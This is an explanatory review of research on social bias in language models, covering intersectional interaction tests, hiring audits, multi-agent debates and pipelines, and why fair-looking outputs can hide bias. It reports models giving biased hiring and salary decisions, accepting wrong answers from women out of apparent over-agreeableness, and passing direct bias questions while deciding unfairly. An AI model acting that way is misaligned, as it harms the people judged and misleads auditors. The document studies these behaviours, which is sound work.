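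To check both approaches, Rahul and colleagues generated artificial data from real model answers. They kept the separate effects but removed every interaction, so any interaction a test flagged was a false positive. They then added interactions of known size to some datasets and counted how many each test found. The table includes a repaired version of the single-attribute criterion, which uses the sign reversals from Addis instead of shuffled labels.

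| Test | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute, repaired | 0.03 | 32% |
| Addis | 0.09 | 84% |

The repair removes nearly all the false flags, so shuffling the labels caused them. The repaired version still misses two thirds of the planted interactions because it measures distance from the population average instead of from the additive prediction. The direction of the interactions explains much of this. When smaller interactions were at a right angle to the sum, the repaired version found none and Addis found 53%. When they pointed the same way as the sum, the repaired version found 43% and Addis found 38%.

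The 84% somewhat overstates how well Addis detects interactions. As Rahul and colleagues point out, the planted pattern copied interactions that Addis had found in real answers, so they were of a kind it detects well. A more familiar method, which fits an interaction term to each score separately, found 76% of the same interactions when the researchers used standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing against the sum, which an auditor can do without Addis. When the planted interactions were half as large, Addis found only 38% of them.

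All these figures are for continuous scores, but questionnaire answers are whole numbers. When answers were rounded to four or five categories, Addis raised a false flag in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. This excludes subgroups in which the rounding itself created a sizeable interaction; including them raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives raised false flags in at least 73% of datasets, but a single flag from Addis on questionnaire answers is still weak evidence.

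### Interactions that remain in real models

In the real answers of 13 open models, Addis flagged an average of 22 subgroups per model on the nine scores, or 3.0%. The single-attribute criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52, or 7.1%, but it flagged 66 in artificial data with no interactions, so its count of 52 is not evidence that any two identities interact. Only about nine subgroups per model appeared on both lists.

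Combining gender identity with sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. These combinations made up less than 2% of the tested subgroups but a third of the flags. Addis flagged transgender people described as queer and those described as heterosexual in all 13 models, and queer men in 12. When five models were tested on a new sample of invented people, both transgender subgroups showed interactions again in all five. Only about half of all flagged subgroups showed interactions again, although the new sample was half the size of the original.

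The three strongest subgroup interactions are not independent. In a balanced table of gender by orientation, departures from the sum of the two effects must total zero in every row and column, so a high value for queer transgender people forces lower values elsewhere. After Rahul and colleagues adjusted for that subgroup, the interaction for queer men appeared in only 4 of the 12 models. When they adjusted for queer men instead, the interaction for queer transgender people remained in all 13 models.

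A more direct experiment changed only two labels in each description. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in every model, typically about five times as large as the interaction between minor changes in age and class. With "woman" instead of "transgender person", the interaction was clearly larger than the age and class interaction in only 5 of the 13 models.

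The same method revealed an interaction between caste and class. Changing a rich Brahmin (the highest caste group) to a poor working-class Dalit (a member of the castes once called untouchable) had a different effect from the sum of changing caste and class separately. In 12 of 13 models, this difference was larger than the one for the minor comparison. The main test could not have found the interaction because too few of the invented people had each combination of caste and class. A subgroup that wasn't flagged may therefore just have been too small to test.

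Most of these interactions are small in practice. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than adding the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The distance is large only because many scores changed slightly. Addis measures the assumptions about people in the models' outputs, which are not necessarily harmful. In this case, the scores showed less anxiety and more sociability than adding the effects would predict.

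Even the direction of the interaction depends on the prompt's wording. In a smaller sample of 3,000 people and 12 models, seven models under the original wording assigned queer transgender people clearly less anxiety than adding the separate effects of the two identities would predict. Five models did so under one complete rewording of the prompts, and one did under another. Gender identity and orientation still interacted in most models under both rewordings. An auditor who used only the original wording could have wrongly reported, as a general finding, that the effects of these identities partly cancel each other.

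### Combinations that contradict themselves

Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently so that they could measure every combination, which produced some unlikely personas, such as a man described as lesbian. When Addis used the individual questionnaire answers instead of the nine scores, it flagged that combination in 11 of the 13 models. But these models may have ignored one of the labels or treated the description as a mistake. The labels' combined effect would then differ from the sum of their separate effects, even if the models had no particular attitude towards people who have both. None of the three strongest interactions involves such a contradiction.

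The interaction contrast requires all four combinations of two changes, even though one combination may describe a person who hardly exists. Rahul and colleagues allowed only religions that occur in each caste, so no Brahmin persona was Muslim, and they could not test caste against religion at all.

### Race and gender in hiring audits

Hiring audits often report effects for particular combinations of race and gender, but many don't test whether the two interact. Rahul and colleagues sort earlier audits by the comparison they make. Armstrong and colleagues (2024), who audited GPT's hiring biases, fitted an interaction term for one outcome at a time. Phutane and colleagues (2026), who studied disability in hiring, checked whether adding a second identity changed the answers more than the first alone. In the artificial data without interactions, a rule like theirs falsely flagged interactions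 in every dataset. Phutane and colleagues' findings could still be right, but their comparison cannot distinguish an interaction from the sum of two separate effects.

Finding that one subgroup scores lowest also doesn't show whether biases interact or simply add up. Keita and colleagues cite a study by An and colleagues (2025) in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. If the model scores women slightly higher and Black applicants slightly lower, adding these two effects is enough to give Black men the lowest scores. The biases interact only if the gap between women's and men's scores is larger or smaller among Black applicants than among others.

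In Keita and colleagues' salary experiment, the gap favoured men in all six racial and ethnic groups. This does not show whether gender interacts with race or ethnicity, because the size of the gap could still differ between groups. For example, gaps of $500 in one group and $2,000 in another would both favour men, but the difference between them would still be an interaction, at least when measured in dollars.

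Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, reports both kinds of comparison. Thirteen versions of commercial chatbots rated three fictitious résumés, with names typical of Black, Hispanic or White men and women, on a scale from 1 to 100. The main analysis, which the paper presents as a test of intersectional bias, compares the ratings for each of the six groups with those for the same résumé without a name. The table shows the differences, in points, for an HR manager's résumé in three of the models.

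| Name | LeChat Medium 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | −2.3 | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| Black man | −3.8 | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Hispanic woman | −1.4 | −4.8 | +0.7 |
| Hispanic man | −4.7 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| White woman | −2.4 | −5.4 | +1.8 |
| White man | −6.3 | −14.9 | −1.6 |

LeChat's rating of White men is the largest effect in the study relative to random variation, partly because the model gave nearly the same rating every time. But adding separate penalties together can explain much of it. Starting from −2.3 for a Black woman, being a man lowers the rating by another 1.5 points and being White by another 0.1, which predicts −3.9 for a White man. The remaining −2.4 is the interaction. With Hispanic applicants as the comparison group, the prediction is −5.7 and only −0.6 remains. The study's most striking "intersectional" result could therefore be mostly a penalty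 for men added to a penalty for having a name.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an underqualified candidate's résumé 8 to 24 points lower with any of the six kinds of name than without one. The large penalty in every group is mainly an effect of having a name, rather than of an interaction between race and gender.

Webster also tested the interaction between race and gender directly and found it statistically significant for both Gemini models on the HR résumé. Flash scored men 9.5 points below women among White applicants but 0.7 points above them among Black applicants. Pro scored men below women in both groups, by 3.4 points among White applicants and 8.4 among Black applicants. Men's disadvantage was therefore larger among White applicants in Flash but larger among Black applicants in Pro.

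This could be a real difference between the models, but the evidence is weak. The p-values of 0.023 and 0.029 are not corrected for multiple testing, and Webster labels them exploratory. With 13 model versions and three résumés, there are 39 possible tests, and about two would produce p-values below 0.05 by chance.

### Personality and gender in stories

The same distinction between addition and interaction applies when a persona combines a gender with a personality. The models in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* wrote short work documents, such as lesson plans and repair checklists, as people in 50 Indian occupations. Each persona was a man or a woman with a high or low level of one of nine traits: the six HEXACO traits, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy.

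The score for each text is its similarity to sentences with stereotypically male words, such as "assertive", minus its similarity to sentences with stereotypically female words, such as "nurturing". The score uses only the most extreme sentence in the text. Machiavellian and psychopathic personas moved the texts towards male stereotypes. This changes the gap between male and female personas only if the shift is larger for one gender.

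The study found larger personality effects for male personas than for female ones, especially for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Its main regression adds the effects of gender, personality, language, occupation and model, with no interaction terms. The researchers instead compared effect sizes from separate regressions for male and female personas, but the main text reports no test of whether the differences exceed chance. Because they crossed every trait with both genders, they could test this in a single regression with gender-by-trait terms.

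Some of the personality effects are also hard to interpret. Agreeableness and honesty-humility moved the texts towards male stereotypes by about as much as psychopathy did, even though the female word list includes "empathetic" and "cooperative". The main text gives one effect per trait and doesn't separate high levels from low ones, so the figure for agreeableness may include personas who hold grudges.

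Personality effects had the same direction in both languages but were smaller in Hindi. When no personality was specified, Hindi texts leaned more towards male stereotypes than English texts did in five of the six models. Language therefore seems to change both the baseline bias and the size of a trait's effect, although this comparison also relies on separate regressions.

A single score can miss how a trait changes the content. When a model wrote as a highly psychopathic domestic worker, the female character planned to shrink her employers' clothes and add spices to their food to give them a stomachache. The male character ordered chicken biryani at the household's expense and wanted to show his employers "who's boss". The researchers see a stereotype here, in which women take revenge secretly and men defy openly. This is one pair of texts, generated at a temperature of 0.7, so the same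 prompts could produce a different contrast in another run.

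## What happens to bias when several models work together

In the experiments described so far, a single model produced each answer. Companies increasingly use multi-agent systems, in which several model instances exchange messages and produce a joint answer. The instances, called agents, can be different models or copies of one model with different personas.

In a debate, all agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own, so a biased agent can persuade the others or be outvoted. In a sequential pipeline, each agent builds on the work of the one before it, and a bias continues unless a later agent corrects it. Some systems also have a judge, an agent that settles disagreements and can block a bias, let it through or add its own. This judge makes the system's decision, unlike the judge models that score answers in a bias test.

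### How voting changes a gap

Combining answers can change a bias score even if the agents never communicate. Suppose three models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, and their errors are independent. If the majority decides, the probability of a wrong rejection is

3p² − 2p³

where p is the probability for one model. The result is 2.8% for men and 10.4% for women. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.6, although women's risk goes from twice that of men to almost four times. If each model instead wrongly rejects 40% of men and 50% of women, the vote gives 35.2% and 50%, and the gap grows to 14.8 points.

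If all three models make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing. Real models are somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all pairs of models agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

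### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Agents that communicate may also conform. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation that physicists developed for magnets. In a simple version, each agent gives either a stereotyped answer, which counts as +1, or the opposite answer, which counts as −1. If m is the average in one round, the average in the next round is approximately

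tanh(Km + b)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The lean that each agent has by itself is b, and K is the pull of the other agents. K is larger when agents conform more or read more of the others' answers. Both K and b shrink as the temperature rises, because random answers weaken any tendency.

If agents have a slight lean of b = 0.1 toward the stereotyped answer and do not influence one another, 55% of them give that answer. The share settles at about 60% when conformity strength K is 0.5, and at about 95% when K is 1.5. Agents with no lean would also reach a consensus at K = 1.5, but on either answer equally often, so the average over many groups would be 50%. The lean alone adds 5 points and conformity alone adds none, but together they add 45. This super-additive interaction requires no change in any agent's own lean. These figures hold for very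 large groups. In groups of three to ten, the change from weak to strong consensus is more gradual.

Okawa tested the theory on 11 models. In one task, groups assigned jobs, such as coordinating security or arranging food, to a person with a woman's or a man's name. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led groups to agree almost unanimously within a few rounds. Higher temperatures largely prevented this. A low temperature makes a single model's answers more repeatable but also makes a group more likely to settle on a shared bias.

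The models also differed in how much they conformed. In the fitted equations, DeepSeek had the strongest pull towards the majority, while the GPT models had a slight pull away from it. The same debate could therefore strengthen a bias with one model and not with another.

### Debate, cooperation and competition

The agents' instructions also affect bias. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four agents questions from three stereotype benchmarks, including BBQ, and told them to cooperate, debate or compete. Some agents had no social identity, while others represented the social groups in the question. The table shows how often all four agents in a GPT-4.1 mini group ended without a stereotyped answer on BBQ.

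| Arrangement | No social identity | Representing the groups in question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Cooperation | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Debate | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Competition | 86.5% | 26.7% |

Competition lowered the score, compared with a single agent, by 6.6 points for agents without an identity and by 59.7 points for agents with one. The drop was 53 points larger with an identity, so the persona and the form of communication clearly interact in this model. The extra drop was 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 9 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, but these models gave more stereotyped answers from the start, so their scores had less room to fall.

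Part of the decline is due to the scoring, since four agents have more chances to fail than one. If four agents each independently avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time, all four would do so only 56% of the time. The debating groups did better than that, so their lower score is not evidence that debate spread a bias, though the competing groups did much worse.

New stereotyped answers appeared mostly in the first round of communication, and few groups recovered from them later. Limiting which agents read each other's answers helped. With five cooperating agents, Llama 3.1 70B scored 71% when every agent read all the others and 84% when the agents formed a chain. Okawa also found that sparser connections helped, as the equation predicts.

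### Comparing teams with their members

These experiments tested groups of copies of one model on stereotype questions. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) instead combined different models and gave them financial tasks. They used ten models from five companies, mostly in teams of three. Twelve teams predicted whether 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether 763 German bank customers were a high credit risk.

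The teams used two discussion formats. In the "memory" format, agents joined a shared discussion and read what the others had written. In "collective refinement", each agent first wrote an answer alone and then revised it after reading the others' drafts. In both formats, discussion ended when all agents agreed. If they had not agreed after five rounds, the last agent's decision was used.

One measure of bias was the difference between a model's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women. Madigan and colleagues highlight three teams from the income task, whose gaps are shown below in percentage points.

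| Team | Members' gaps, in order | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The team with Mistral Nemo had a larger gap than any of its members, and the team with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller one. The team with Grok and Claude fell between its members in collective refinement and matched Claude, its least biased member, in the memory format. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from the bias of its members.

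With only 488 people, however, these differences may be noise. At an accuracy of about 80%, each gap has a 95% interval of at least ±7 points. Comparing a team with one of its members is more precise because both judged the same people. But even if the team and the member disagreed on only 5% of people, the change in the gap would be uncertain by about ±4 points, and the Mistral team's gap was only about 2 points above that of its most biased member.

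The full results make the Mistral team look unusual. Seventeen teams have exactly three listed members and results in both formats, which gives 34 joint accuracy gaps. Only two of these, both from the Mistral team, were larger than every member's gap, so on this measure discussion rarely made a team worse than its worst member. Eleven were smaller than every member's gap, and 21 were within the members' range. If a team's gap were a random draw from the same range as its members' gaps, about eight or nine of the 34 would be the largest and as many the smallest.

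### Where the extreme increases come from

Madigan and colleagues also compared each team with each of its members separately:

proportional change = (team's bias − member's bias) / member's bias

The typical change was small. The accuracy gap shrank by a median of 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. But on the income task, it grew by at least 38% in 5% of comparisons and by at least 129% in 1%. The largest increases were bigger for precision, the share of people predicted to have a high income who really do. The precision gap grew by a median of 6%, and by at least 920% in the top 1% of comparisons.

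Such a tail can arise without any amplification. Suppose three members have gaps of 1, 5 and 9 points, and their team has a gap of 5. The team's gap is in the middle, but the changes relative to each member are +400%, 0% and −44%, which average to an increase of 119%. The average is positive because a gap can shrink by at most 100% but can grow by much more, especially when the member's gap is close to zero.

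The most extreme results on the income task are of this kind. Grok's precision gap was 2.3 points, and its team's gap in the memory format was 25.6, about eleven times as large. But the team also included Claude, which had a gap of 27.7. The largest increase in the accuracy gap, 133%, compares a team's gap of 12.1 points with GPT-4o mini's 5.2. The other two members had gaps of 10.8 and 14.2. In both cases, the team's gap was between those of its least and most biased members.

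On the credit task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy gap was only 0.6 points, or about two people in a group of 380. One of its teams had a gap of 4.4 points, an increase of more than 600%. This is far above the 131% that the paper gives as the 99th percentile for this task, so the paper's summary of the largest increases doesn't match its detailed results.

The comparison between teams and single models is also uneven, because the single models were prompted not to give reasons, while the debating models were prompted to give them. Any difference could therefore come from the reasoning instead of the discussion. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning alone can strengthen a model's preference for one gender. A fairer baseline would let each single model explain its answer too.

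The paper's advice to test the whole system before using it holds even without the extreme cases. A lender's customers receive the team's decision, and a team that is only as biased as its worst member may still be more biased than the single model it replaced.

### Chains in which preferences grow

In a pipeline, later agents often treat earlier answers as evidence. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, measured how preferences change along such chains. They turned 70 scenarios from a bias benchmark by the AI company Anthropic into choices among three people who differed in age, gender and race, such as three patients waiting for the same kidney. Each agent gave the three people probabilities that added up to 100%, along with a reason, which the following agents read.

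The paper's main measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With three options, the version in the paper's worked examples equals two thirds of the difference between the largest and smallest probabilities. An agent that answers 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.27, and a later agent that answers 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.40. Dividing a later agent's score by the first agent's average score gives the relative Gini, which shows how much the preference has grown.

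In tests of eight models, the relative Gini tended to rise along chains of four identical agents. It also rose when the agents had different professions (doctor, lawyer, engineer and merchant) or different functions, such as analyst and summariser. An agent assigned to re-examine the earlier answers sometimes lowered the relative Gini slightly, but it rose again at the next step.

The Gini coefficient measures how decisive an answer is, regardless of whom it favors. In one of the kidney scenarios, the agents preferred a 50-year-old to patients aged 80 and 90 because the younger patient would probably live longer with the transplant. A growing preference for that patient raises the score as much as a growing preference based on race would. The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the results don't show how they would answer without that instruction.

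The final choices of a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger people, women and Black people, which is better evidence of a shared direction. Li and colleagues also added to a visa scenario one sentence saying that innovations often come from young people. The first agent then strongly preferred the youngest applicant, and the later agents reinforced this choice. Without the sentence, the chain's answers stayed balanced. This is a single example, but it illustrates how a chain can enlarge the effect of a small change to the prompt.

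### A judge between two predictors

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately put biases into pipelines and measured the outputs. Their agents predicted which students at a school would fail a course in mathematics or Portuguese. The simplest system had only a prediction agent, and the two-agent pipeline added an explanation agent that summarised patterns in the data for it.

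The three-agent pipeline added a judge and a conventional statistical program trained on other students' records. If the program and the prediction agent agreed on whether a student would fail, the pipeline kept the program's estimate. If they disagreed, the judge decided.

The researchers secretly instructed one or more agents to favour women or men in borderline cases. They tested five models and used the same model for all agents in a run. Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, is

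FBS = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂)

where b is a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction and r is the rate with it. Group 1 is the favoured group, and group 2 is the other one. Suppose the system predicts that 30% of women and 30% of men will fail, and that an instruction to favour women changes these figures to 20% and 35%. The FBS is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. This is the two-way contrast between gender and instruction, so any bias that was there before cancels out.

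According to the paper's abstract, the joint bias exceeds the sum of the individual agents' biases. The next table has the figures to check this for the three-agent pipeline in mathematics, with instructions to favour women. The first three columns of figures show the FBS when only one agent received the instruction.

| Model | Explanation | Prediction | Judge | Sum | All three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
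| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Gemini's joint effect is almost twice the sum. The excess is 0.178, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.07 assuming the published errors are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.4's joint effect exceeds the sum by only 0.033, with an uncertainty of about ±0.10. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, but these differences are also within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues write that other models show similar patterns, but in this table only Gemini's joint effect clearly exceeds the sum.

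Even Gemini's result depends on the pipeline and the course. In the two-agent pipeline for mathematics, its joint effect was 0.497, less than the 0.704 sum of its separate effects (0.228 and 0.476). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this combination was sub-additive. In the three-agent pipeline for Portuguese, Gemini's joint effect was 0.140 against a sum of 0.113, a difference that chance could easily produce.

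The judge's position explains why Gemini's biases could reinforce each other in the three-agent pipeline. A biased judge has little influence if it receives few cases, and a biased prediction agent has little influence if a fair judge overrules it. In a hypothetical example, 5% of women's cases go to the judge, which decides 30% of them in the woman's favour, so it helps 1.5% of women. If a biased prediction agent sends 30% of women's cases to the same judge, the share helped rises to 9%. If only the judge is biased and decides 90% of the cases it receives in the woman's favour, the share is 4.5%. With both biases, it is 27%.

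The judge helps 9% of women (30% × 30%) when only the prediction agent is biased, and 4.5% (5% × 90%) when only the judge is biased. Adding the two increases to the 1.5% baseline would give 12%, but the actual result when both are biased is 27% (30% × 90%). The effects multiply because the two agents act one after the other.

Gemini's figures fit this explanation. Giving the instruction to both the explanation and prediction agents produced an FBS of 0.141, less than the sum of their separate effects. Giving it to the judge as well raised the FBS by 0.225, but instructing the judge had an effect of only 0.008 when the other agents were unbiased. Testing the judge alone would therefore have missed almost all of its contribution.

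The pipeline with the judge still reduced the effect of a single biased agent. When only the prediction agent was instructed to favour women, the average FBS in mathematics was 74% lower in the three-agent pipeline than in the two-agent one. The statistical program doesn't read prompts, so the instruction couldn't affect it. But each test in mathematics covered only 79 students. The biases also came from explicit instructions, so the results may not apply to biases that models learn in training.

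### Whether to mix providers

Copies of one model share its biases, so combining models from different companies seems like a way to reduce bias. Mixed groups can be more accurate. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that eight agents drawn from a mixture of models answered up to 14 percentage points more logic questions correctly than eight agents of the best single model.

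That benefit doesn't necessarily extend to bias. An agent with the right answer to a logic problem can often show the others why it is right, but a stereotype that the agents share may go unchallenged. Mixing models can also go wrong when they vote, because several weaker models that make the same mistake may outvote a strong one, as *RAL2M* (2026) notes. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) presents a method for choosing models whose errors differ, but warns that the method doesn't target social bias and that users should test the resulting team for bias separately.

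Li and colleagues tested mixing models as a remedy, using GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. The agents formed a fully connected network, in which each layer receives the answers from all earlier layers. By the fourth iteration, the relative Gini, which compares the strength of each system's preference with its own starting point, was 2.04 with GPT-4o mini alone, 1.20 with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 with the mixture. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing models is not a solution, because the preference still grew. But it grew much less than with GPT-4o mini alone, and less than the midpoint of the two single-model results (1.62). Because the starting points may differ, these figures don't show which system ended with the strongest preference.

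Okawa reached a more favourable conclusion with groups of three agents that chose between two options. Okawa pushed the agents towards one option or the other with varying strength. The final average, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of identical agents, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek.

These two results are compatible. In Okawa's equation for mixed groups, the group's response is the average of its members' responses, so models that conform less offset those that conform more. A mixed group should usually do better than copies of its worst member, but not necessarily better than copies of its best. Mixing is therefore more useful when a company doesn't know which of its models is the most biased.

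The study by Madigan and colleagues cannot settle this question because it included no teams made of copies of one model. However, a team of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini) had a smaller accuracy gap than any of its members in both formats and on both tasks, which is a counterexample to the idea that using several providers is what reduces bias. The only three-member team with a larger gap than any of its members had models from three companies. The data are too noisy for either result to show much about providers in general.

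Choosing models for how they behave may matter more than choosing them for variety. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* found that companies ranked in a fairly consistent order across 14 undesirable tendencies. Many of the clearest differences were in how readily their models defer to other people's views. If that deference also makes agents conform to one another, replacing a deferential model could help more than adding a model from another provider. But the study tested models one at a time and treats mixing providers as an open question. It also found that models from the same company can differ about as much as the companies do.

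Another option is to hide who wrote each answer in a debate, as *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes. This is meant to prevent two problems: an agent may defer to an answer because a peer wrote it, or stick to an answer because it recognises it as its own. Unlike mixing models, this works with a single provider, but it doesn't remove stereotypes that all the agents share.

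## Why outputs that look fair or realistic can still be biased

A company without time for large experiments may ask a model whether it treats women and men alike, count how often it refuses, or have someone read a sample of its answers. These surface checks test only whether outputs seem fair or plausible. A biased configuration can pass them because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average, the model has learned in training how to answer direct questions about bias, its answers contain nothing that can be scored, or realistic text is not necessarily accurate data.

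### Opposite gaps that cancel

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model with two prompts, using 500 men and 500 women for each.

| Prompt | Men advanced | Women advanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 45% | +10 points |
| B | 45% | 55% | −10 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap between men and women averages zero across the two prompts, although the model treats them differently under each one. Gender therefore has no main effect, but the two-way contrast between gender and prompt is 20 points.

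Collecting more data makes this worse. With these numbers, the 95% interval for the average gap is about ±4 points. Testing ten times as many people would narrow it to ±1.4 points and make the result look even more reassuring.

Zero is the right answer if the company picks a prompt at random for each applicant, because men and women then have the same chance of advancing. If it uses prompt A for engineering jobs and prompt B for office jobs, men get more of the engineering interviews and women more of the office ones. If prompt A handles 80% of applications, the overall gap is 6 points in men's favor (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10).

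An auditor could instead average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their direction, which gives 10 points here. But even an unbiased model would have an average above zero, because chance always produces some gap. With 500 men and 500 women per prompt, that average would be about 2.5 points. Reporting each prompt's gap with its own interval avoids both problems.

Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out when averaged. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models' decisions disadvantaged Black people but favoured gay candidates, so an average over all groups would understate both effects.

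### Direct questions and decisions

GPT-4 did well on the existing bias tests that Bai and colleagues tried. It correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions, wrote about different groups in a similar tone, and gave answers that differed minimally between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

They then gave it two less direct tests. One was a word-association test like the one Feng and colleagues later used. The score is

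bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven "girl" subjects were humanities and five of the seven "boy" subjects were sciences, for a score of 0.43 (5/7 + 5/7 − 1). In another example, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1.

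In the other test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then recommended a task or job for each. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White candidate for an executive's. Across all eight models, each test showed a statistically clear bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the recommendations were less biased than the word associations. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own responses, it mostly failed to detect the bias.

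The result also depended on the type of decision. When each prompt included only one person, GPT-4 agreed to favourable decisions about 97% of the time for marginalised groups and 93% for others. For unfavourable decisions, it agreed 85% and 59% of the time. An auditor who asked only about favourable decisions, such as promotions and science degrees, would therefore have found a gap of about 4 points and missed the 26-point gap for unfavourable ones.

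Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that such results are unsurprising. Training against bias mainly changes a model's responses to prompts like the training examples, so other prompts can still bring out what it learned earlier. Developers also can't remove every association with a group, because some are accurate and useful, such as the association between women and yoga in Western countries, where more women than men do it.

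Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations in larger models, and there is some evidence that this pattern has continued in newer models. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were among the models with the strongest associations between the street language and migrant families' names, while the smaller Qwen3-30B had almost none.

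Gan and colleagues found that a model's choice and its stated reason often conflict about a stereotype, so reading the model's explanations cannot replace examining its decisions.

### From knowledge questions to salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks in four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus.

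| Task | Who has the identity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer knowledge questions | The model | 5 of 720 comparisons statistically clear |
| Grade a user's answer | The user | Every clear difference favoured women |
| Advise on a starting salary | The user | 111 of 400 comparisons statistically clear |

In the first task, the prompt told the model that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee. The model then answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects. Only five of the 720 comparisons between personas were statistically significant, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

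These tests could not detect small differences. Each comparison used 100 questions, so two personas' scores counted as different only if they were at least 4 to 6 points apart, depending on the version of the test. But the published scores don't suggest a pattern that the tests missed. Averaged over the eight high-school subjects, female and male personas' scores differed by at most 1.4 points in any model, and which gender scored higher varied.

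In the second task, the user stated a sex and gave an answer, and the model judged whether the answer was correct. Where the results for women and men clearly differed, the model accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. The 18 subjects, four models, and separate tests for right and wrong answers made 144 comparisons. About seven clear differences could arise by chance, but chance would not make them all point the same way. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that training may have made models too agreeable towards groups that are often stereotyped. If so, the bias would look like kindness in a quick check, even though it left some women with wrong answers.

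In the third task, users asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The models gave 30 answers for each combination of identity, job field and level. About 28% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Women often got lower figures than men, refugees mostly got low figures, and expatriates tended to get high ones.

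Thirty repeated answers in dollars can reveal a much smaller difference than 100 answers marked right or wrong, so the rise from under 1% of comparisons to 28% doesn't show that bias was forty times as strong in the salary task. The identity also belonged to the model in the first task and to the user in the other two, so more than the task changed. "Expatriate" may suggest a well-paid professional, which could justify part of the salary difference. Even so, an auditor who used only the knowledge questions would have missed the salary gaps.

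Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the identities with the highest salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The male Asian expatriate was given a clearly higher salary than the female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 tests. They write that the bias "tends to compound", but adding the separate gaps would also produce a large difference between these two personas.

### Perfect answers and refusals

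A test can reveal bias only if the model's answers differ in ways the test can compare. The BBQ bias score, for example, shrinks as a model makes fewer errors. At GPT-4's accuracy of 98%, the score cannot exceed 2 on the percentage scale, even if every error follows a stereotype.

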